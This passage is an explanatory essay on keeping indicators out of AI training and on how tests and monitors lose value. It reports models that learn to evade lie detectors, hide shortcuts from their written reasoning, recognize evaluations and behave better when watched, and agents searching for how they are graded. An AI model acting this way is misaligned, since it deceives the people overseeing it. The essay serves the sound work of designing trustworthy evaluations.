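A developer that keeps an indicator out of training still has to decide how to use the result. One example is the company whose adviser raised its users' scores on a questionnaire about concern for outsiders, with donations as the held-out indicator. The company could add donations to the training reward, so that they are no longer held out. It could keep donations out of training, build several versions of the adviser, and release one whose users donate enough. Or it could release the version it had already planned to and publish the donation figures next to the questionnaire scores.

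These uses put very different amounts of optimization pressure on donations. Optimization pressure is how strongly training, selection or incentives push a measure upward. Training makes a huge number of small changes to the adviser and keeps the ones that raise donations. Choosing among finished versions applies less pressure, because the company has only one result per version to act on. Reporting adds no pressure as long as nobody acts on the report.

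### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that using a test to reject finished models is different in kind from training against the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes his example. Developers have a list of training ideas, but only one in ten produces an aligned AI, meaning one that behaves as they intend for the right reasons. They also have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. A misaligned AI that fails the test would need only a slight change to pass.

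Suppose the developers pick an idea at random, train a model, and test it once at the end. If it fails, they throw it away and start again with another random idea. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

= (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1.

Odds of one to one are a probability of 50%. Out of 1,000 training runs, 100 would produce aligned models and 900 would produce misaligned ones. In each group, 90 models would pass. Since 180 of the 1,000 models pass, the developers should expect to need 1 / 0.18, or about 5.6, runs to get a model that passes.

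Now suppose they penalize the model during training whenever it fails the test. A slight change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, so training will probably make that change long before it makes the model aligned. Nearly all the misaligned models then pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. This result rests on a judgment about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

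The difference is like that between testing the applicants to Koretz's magazine on 40 unannounced words and handing them the words beforehand.

Reporting the test result does not make it less informative, but it does not improve the model either. If the developers release their first model whatever its result, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, just as it would without a test. Readers of the report can revise that estimate to 50% if the model passed, or to about 1% if it failed.

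### When developers learn from failures

The 50% figure assumes that a failed run has no influence on the next one. But developers try to find out why a model failed, and then adjust the data or the reward. Some adjustments will make models better, but others will only help misaligned models pass the test, even if nobody intends that.

Suppose that after several rounds of this, half of the misaligned models pass. The odds that a passing model is aligned become (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.2, or a probability of only about 17%. The share of runs that pass has tripled, from 18% to 54%, which could be mistaken for progress.

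It could even be progress. If the developers had improved their methods so that 55% of runs produced aligned models, and the test still caught 90% of the misaligned ones, 54% of models would also pass, and about 92% of those would be aligned.

| What the developers do | Aligned models among all runs | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
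| Reject failures and retry at random | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Adjust after failures, and mainly learn to pass | 10% | 50% | 17% | 1.9 |
| Adjust after failures, and really improve the models | 55% | 10% | 92% | 1.9 |
| Train against the test | 10% | Nearly all | About 10% | About 1 |

The pass rate can't distinguish 17% from 92%. A state official who looks only at rising state test scores has the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is another test that played no part in the adjustments.

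Retrying also works less well when the training ideas succeed or fail together. They usually come from the same people and rest on the same understanding of AI. Suppose the list of ideas is equally likely to be fairly good, so that one run in five produces an aligned model, or entirely worthless. On average, one run in ten still produces an aligned model. But developers who keep retrying will eventually get a passing model from either list. That model would be aligned 69% of the time if the list is good and never if it is worthless, so the overall chance is about 35%. After a long series of failures, developers should therefore doubt the list rather than simply try again.

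MacDermott accepts that his method may not achieve much. If only 1% of runs produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Several tests can do better than one if their errors are independent. With the original numbers, a model that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned, although the developers would need about 11 runs to find a model that passed both. Moral tests often share sources and formats, so the chance would probably be lower for a model that passed two of them.

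### When training on the indicator is the better choice

A published reply to MacDermott points out that his comparison holds the share of aligned models fixed at 10%. Training on an indicator usually makes it a worse test, but it may also produce more aligned models, and the chance of ending up with an aligned model depends on both effects. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developers would do better than the 50% chance they get by rejecting models that fail, and they would need only one training run. If half of the misaligned models still failed the test after training, the share would only have to rise to about 36% to match that 50%.

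According to the reply, such a gain is most plausible early in training, when a model is still too weak to fake good results and its values are forming. A small push toward honesty then might last, while the same push on a capable model might only teach it to hide its dishonesty.

The choice also depends on how many training runs developers can afford. Those who can afford only three, and who will release the third model even if it fails, end up with an aligned model about 23% of the time. Training on the indicator would be better for them if it raised the share of aligned models above 23%, even if it ruined the test.

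But some failures are worse than others, so the share of aligned models is not all that matters. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides misaligned models into those that a monitor catches and those that evade it. If training removes only the detectable kind, both aligned models and undetectably misaligned ones become more likely.

Let *a* be the share of aligned models before this training and *w* the share that are detectably misaligned. To avoid making undetectable misalignment more likely, training has to multiply the ratio of aligned to undetectably misaligned models by at least

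1 + *w*/*a*.

In MacDermott's example, 81% of all runs produce misaligned models that fail the test and 9% produce misaligned models that pass, so the ratio would have to rise by a factor of 1 + 0.81/0.10, or 9.1. Oddly, the formula implies that training against a monitor has to raise the ratio further if the monitor catches more misaligned models.

Rejecting models that fail the check raises the same risk. The developers' first model has a 9% chance of being misaligned without showing it, but the model they finally accept has a 50% chance. Rejection is still worthwhile if they would otherwise have released a model from the first run without checking it. It may not be if they could have released nothing, or used strict safeguards with a model they knew to be misaligned.

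Experiments suggest that training against a detector can produce models that are mostly honest or models that lie and evade the detector. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by FAR, an AI safety organization, in which a lie detector examined a model's internal activity and influenced its rewards. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when the training kept the models close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. MacDermott's 10% is therefore a reasonable guess for a test that is easy to evade, but too pessimistic for one that is hard to evade.

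A test of moral character is more likely to be the easy kind. Experimenters can check a lie detector because they know which answers are false. A developer that trained an adviser to raise donations would not have a known answer showing whether users had become more generous or just felt guilty.

### A reserved score that rose and then fell

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a held-out score changes as developers optimize a different one. Their experiments used GPT-3 series models, which are now many generations old, but the design closely parallels a school audit.

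Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Testing how accurate such predictions remain would have required Gao and colleagues to collect an expensive number of human judgments. Instead of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and called its scores the gold scores. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A small model's score was the target indicator, and the gold score was the held-out indicator.

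They raised the target score in two ways. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn higher scores. In best-of-*n* sampling, the unchanged language model writes *n* answers to each prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the target score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

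gold score = *d*(α − β*d*).

*d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual answers. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast that rise slows and reverses. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the gain. If the score peaked when choosing the best of 10 answers, the gain would be gone when choosing the best of about 740.

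This seems to conflict with MacDermott, because best-of-*n* sampling also chooses among finished products without any training. But his developers stop at the first model that passes. Picking the highest score out of hundreds is much stronger selection, and the highest scores often contain the largest errors. Ordinary random errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the target score, but wouldn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because the chosen answers became unlike anything the small reward model had seen in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are no longer better.

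A company that builds half a dozen advisers and accepts the first one whose users donate a set amount is close to MacDermott's case. If it generated thousands of variants and released the one whose users donated the most, it would be closer to picking the best of 740.

The gold score could reveal the decline because nobody was using it to train or choose anything. A developer could also have used it to decide when to stop optimizing, and would have ended up with a better model. This is a mild form of selection, because the held-out indicator affects only how far the model is optimized toward the target.

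The experiment leaves out some dangers. The gold score came from a model, so the experiment could not have shown a gap between that score and what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate their reward models deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

A reward model trained on more data can withstand more optimization before the gold score falls, but this benefit grows very slowly, so holding some data back sacrifices little of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, a developer who kept a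 tenth of 100,000 comparisons out of training would lose only about 0.5% of it.

That calculation applies to holding back more of the same kind of data. Donations may contain information that no number of questionnaires would supply, so keeping them out of training could be a greater loss.

### When training reaches a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. This reasoning can work as a held-out indicator if training does not reward or punish it. Google has published figures from a training run that did put direct pressure on the reasoning.

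The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They concern shortcuts, which earn a model reward without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

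If those features track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model only by its words would have concluded that it was cheating far less.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the reasoning remained useful, but it had become a worse indicator because the drop in mentions made the model look better.

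OpenAI accidentally let some of its graders (the systems that score a model's work during training) see its models' reasoning, apparently with little harm. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a score for how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behavior stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

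The two cases probably differed in how strongly training pushed the model to change its written reasoning. At OpenAI, letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, so a model had little to gain by changing what it wrote. Google's model probably got higher rewards when it left its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

Conflict between rewards may matter too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that rewarding the content of a model's reasoning makes it less useful for monitoring when that reward conflicts with the reward for the final answer. If a model is rewarded for taking shortcuts but penalized for admitting them, it gets the most reward by taking them without admitting it. Suppose the company penalized the moral adviser whenever its reasoning contained a plan to make users feel guilty, but still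 rewarded it for higher questionnaire scores. If guilt raised the scores, the adviser might learn to make users feel guilty without writing down a plan.

### Reporting and then deciding

A company best protects its held-out indicator by only reporting it, but the report doesn't help users if donations have not risen and the company releases the adviser anyway. If customers or regulators respond to the figures, the company has a reason to raise donations, much as Michigan had a reason to raise its NAEP scores after a state law made them a goal.

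In the discussion of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, one commenter would keep monitors as far from training as possible, because training against them destroys a measuring device and developers have an incentive to claim success whether or not they have succeeded. The opposing view is that developers may as well train on examples of failures that are frequent and individually do little harm, such as a model quietly doing less than its best, because they gain little from seeing the same failure again and again.

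The two positions are easier to reconcile when a company has several indicators. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some measures in training and saving others for evaluation, and choosing them so that they fail in different ways. The company could train its adviser on the questionnaire and use donations to reject bad versions. It could then report a third measure that had influenced neither step, such as whether the people around a user notice any change. It would have to state in advance what result would stop the release. The third measure would also need different weaknesses from the other two, and even the second was hard to find.

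## How long would the indicator stay unoptimized?

How long a held-out indicator stays useful depends mostly on how often people use it and how much about it leaks out, and only a little on its age. A company could keep using a private set of moral dilemmas for ten years if it looked at one result a year. The set could become worthless within months if engineers checked it every evening and adjusted the model based on the results, or as soon as the questions got into the training data.

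### What can someone learn from 100 scores?

If a coin flip decided each correct answer on a private test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, test-takers could only guess. They should score about 50%, with luck typically moving the score by 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

If the guesser now submits 100 random answer sheets and sees the total score of each, the best sheet will probably get about 54%. Picking the best of many attempts always gives an inflated score, but the inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. It would take billions of sheets for the best one to reach 60%.

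The guesser can get there by combining 100 sheets. About half scored below 50%, and the guesser reverses every answer on those. Each sheet is then right slightly more than half the time (51.3% on average). Next, the guesser answers each question the way most of the 100 sheets do. The small advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 60%. On 1,000 new questions the guesser would be back at 50%, because the guesser has learned nothing about the subject.

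With *k* looks at a test of *n* questions, the combined sheet's expected score is about

Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For 100 looks and 1,000 questions, the point is 0.25 and the share is 60%.

| Looks at a 1,000-question test | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

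Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, summarize the general rules. If people fix all *k* looks at a test of *n* items in advance, the largest error grows roughly as the square root of (log *k*)/*n*. If each look can depend on earlier results, the error can grow as the square root of *k*/*n*. Going from 100 looks to 10,000 multiplies the error by about 1.4 in the first case and by as much as 10 in the second. In the coin-flip example, only the combined sheet uses earlier scores, so using the results once is enough to inflate the score.

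Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simpler version of this attack, which throws away the sheets that score below 50% and would score about 57% here. They also prove that the attack still works when the scores are rounded, as long as each reported score is within 1/√*n* of the true one (about three percentage points on this test).

Nobody is likely to do this to a moral test on purpose, but a team would do something similar by accident if it tried 100 small changes to an AI adviser and kept every change that raised the score.

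The company that measures its users' donations is in a better position, because it tests each version of its adviser on new people, so chance results don't build up from one version to the next. But it can still overestimate how good the version it picks is. If it tries 20 equally good versions on 800 users each, the highest-scoring one will beat the average by about 0.07 SD by chance, compared with the gain of 0.10 SD in the earlier example. Testing that version again on new users would correct this.

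### Can a developer look without learning too much?

Researchers have designed ways to answer a developer's questions about held-out data while revealing little of it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how reusing held-out data can inflate a score. The researchers generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random characteristics and a coin-flip label, and held out half of them. An analyst looked for characteristics that seemed to predict the label in both halves and built a rule from the 500 strongest. No rule could be expected to beat 50% on new records, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half, because the analyst had used that half both to choose the characteristics and to grade the rule.

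Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out data. For a moral benchmark with a public half and a private half, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a model and its score on the public half.
2. The program calculates the model's score on the private half without revealing it.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a set amount, such as four percentage points, the program returns the public score. The developer learns only that the scores roughly agree.
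4. If they differ by more, the program returns the private score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer can't work out the private answers by submitting many nearly identical models. On a 1,000-question test, one question changes a score by 0.1 points, and noise of about one point hides that. In the simulation, the method kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. When 20 of the characteristics did predict the label, the analyst still found a good rule.

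The program doesn't strictly need a public half, because it can check any prediction. The company could predict that its new adviser will raise donations by 0.10 SD, and the program would reveal a figure only if the prediction was badly wrong.

However, a moral test could not be large enough for the formal guarantee. The formula in the proof requires more than 13 million held-out questions to keep 20 answers accurate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of three. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for direct use, and their simulation used looser ones.

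They also analyze a plainer method that does better at a realistic size. Suppose the developer learns only whether each model passed, and testing stops after three failures. After 20 answers there are 1,351 possible records of passes and failures, compared with more than a million if failures were unlimited. Each record could lead the developer to a different next model, so the chance of a badly misleading score is at most 1,351 times what it would be for a model chosen without looking. On a test of 1,000 questions, the chance of an error larger than eight percentage points is at most

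1,351 × 2e^(−2 × 0.08² × 1,000) ≈ 0.7%.

With unlimited failures, the same calculation gives no guarantee at all.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests, where people expect to see their scores. It reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant can see only about 100 new scores, however often they submit. The Ladder hides most of the small lucky differences that the majority vote depends on. The bound on its error grows as the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 1.26. Contestants would lose little, since the ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest.

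The protection weakens if one person can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten teams inside a company each receive their own scores, the indicator might therefore need ten times as many questions, unless the teams share a single record of the best score so far.

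### Why did older benchmarks hold up so well?

These calculations describe the worst case. When researchers looked for damage in real benchmarks, they found surprisingly little.

ImageNet, a photo-recognition benchmark from 2012, has 50,000 test images. By 2019 researchers had published hundreds of results on it and had probably checked thousands more. Feldman and colleagues note that the best models still did well on a newly collected set of images. One reason may be that each image has 1,000 possible labels. In the worst case, the number of checks needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. Their best attempt to inflate a model's ImageNet score raised it by only about three percentage points after 5,000 checks.

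*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on one part of a test set. Kaggle keeps the scores on the other part secret until the end and uses them to choose the winner. The two scores usually matched closely, and even among the best entries the difference was typically less than one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had an obvious defect. One contest had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from just seven people.

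Blum and Hardt suggest as an explanation that people who check only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best already behave as if the Ladder were in place.

A moral test may be easier to overfit, because many moral questions have two possible answers, not 1,000. And if a few people write 1,000 dilemmas, the dilemmas may be so similar that they provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones, as with the recordings from seven people. The Kaggle result is also narrow, because in most contests the two parts of the test set were random samples of the same data. Like a parallel form, the second part couldn't show whether the data were a poor guide to the real task.

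### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the test and its answers. This danger mattered less in those contests.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers reviewed each problem, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it that February.

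One reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem from the identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

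The hidden tests also rejected correct work. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore have had trouble scoring much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, but its guide, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

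ImageNet was still useful after seven years of heavy use, while SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, largely because the solutions to its problems had been public from the start. A higher score could therefore come from better programming or from better recall. Some correct answers were also marked wrong. Neither problem depended on people looking at the results too often.

A fix could also pass the automated tests without being good enough to accept. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to judge fixes that had passed. The fixes came from projects that account for 95 of the 500 problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of them ("PRs" are proposed changes to the code). The maintainers' judgments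 worked as an audit of the benchmark.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken problems. It could pass them because the tests are too weak to catch incomplete work, or because it guesses or remembers requirements that the problem doesn't state.

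### Leaks that don't involve looking

A moral benchmark can end up in training data in the same way. OpenAI recommends putting passwords on published test files and filtering training data for canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that mark a file as test material. But a password doesn't help once someone copies the questions into a blog post, and filtering works only if the copies keep the marker. Writing the questions privately is safer but costs more.

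Even a description of the test can compromise it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial documents about the design of evaluations then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without ever mentioning that they were being tested. Suppose the company announces that it audits its adviser by offering users $10 to keep or donate. A later version, trained on text that includes the announcement, might encourage giving whenever a user mentions a spare $10. The company could publish the result that would stop a release, but it should keep the details of the task private for as long as the task is in use.

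People also remember what they learn about the indicator, so deleting the file doesn't remove all the information. An engineer who has read the private dilemmas can't forget them when writing the next set of training examples, and one who has seen only the scores will remember which changes seemed to help. Ten pass-or-fail results have 1,024 possible combinations, and a developer could take a different next step for each.

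Training on a similar measure can make an indicator uninformative even if nobody trains on the indicator itself. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI note that developers turn misbehavior they catch in real use into new evaluations, then try to improve their models' scores. This is sensible, but it may favor models that are good at working out what the evaluators want. If a held-out indicator covers the same misbehavior, it gradually becomes a test of something the model has practiced. The adviser company would face this problem if it kept donations out of training but rewarded the adviser for getting users to volunteer, because making users feel guilty could increase both donations and volunteering.

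### What if the model recognizes the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found that the share of its responses to alignment tests that contained such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of the training was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests, so the model wasn't just recognizing material it had practiced. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests.

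*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a similar pattern in an open model. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being evaluated.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Late in the capabilities training, 54.9% of o3's responses on this test included reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, compared with 2.7% in the released model. Misbehavior on the test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing those thoughts down.

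The evidence on whether awareness of being evaluated changes models' behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that awareness had little effect on open models' benchmark results, and by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness made covert harmful behavior more common and adding it made it rarer.

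Even a partial effect could mislead an audit. Suppose an adviser manipulates users in 30% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fifth of tests, the measured rate is 24%. If the next version recognizes three fifths, the measured rate falls to 12%, although users are no better off. A constant rate of test recognition would not create a false trend, just as constant low effort doesn't on NAEP, but a rising rate makes the model appear to improve.

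Adding more test questions won't solve this if they all contain the same clues that the model is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between tests and real use. The limit depends on how much information the model has about which situation it is in. Training models to ignore this information reduced the difference in experiments, but the results varied between models, and the method can't guarantee that the difference disappears.

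The company could avoid much of the problem by measuring users instead of the model. An adviser can't easily tell which of its ordinary conversations are with people who will be offered $10 after a month, as long as nobody mentions the study to it. But some AI agents in 2026 searched for information about how they were graded, so the company would also have to keep its audit plans off any system the adviser can reach.

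### When to retire the indicator

The company should decide in advance how many looks it will allow. With 1,000 coin-flip questions, it could allow only about four full scores before the majority-vote attack could add more than about two percentage points. With 10,000 questions, it could allow about 40. Ordinary developers seem to do much less damage than that attack, so a limit of 20 pass-or-fail answers and three failures is a reasonable starting point for a 1,000-question test. With one look per release and four releases a year, the test would last up to five years, but an engineer who looked every working day would use it up within a month.

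Someone other than the developers should keep the count. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. An embedded evaluator could hold the private questions, run the tests and log every look. Charnock and colleagues also want detailed public reports at least every three months. For a held-out indicator, those reports should include only whether the model passed, because developers could learn more from detailed scores.

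Fresh questions replace old ones that may have leaked and also help reveal leaks. If a model does better on the old questions than on the new ones, it may have seen the old ones. With 500 questions in each set and scores near 70%, chance typically produces a difference of about three percentage points, so a gap of six or more would be a warning. The new questions might also be harder, which the company could check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote either.

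The new set shouldn't consist only of questions that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that when researchers keep collecting such questions and retraining models on them, progress can stall after a few rounds.

The company should also write a retirement rule before it sees any results, since it will be tempted to keep an indicator that makes its product look good. The rule might look like this:

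| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The looks or the permitted failures run out | Retire the whole set |
| A model reproduces a private question or answer | Remove that question, and retire the set if the model knows several |
| Scores on old questions exceed scores on equally hard new ones by more than two standard errors | Retire the old questions |
| A team trains a model on the indicator or on something very similar | Treat it as a target indicator from then on |
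| A new version recognizes the test more often than the last one did | Stop comparing versions on this test until someone redesigns it |

A replacement should be ready before the old set runs out. If the company uses both for one round, it can link their scores and avoid the break in scores that occurs when a state changes its test. The company can then use the retired questions in training, where they may still do some good.
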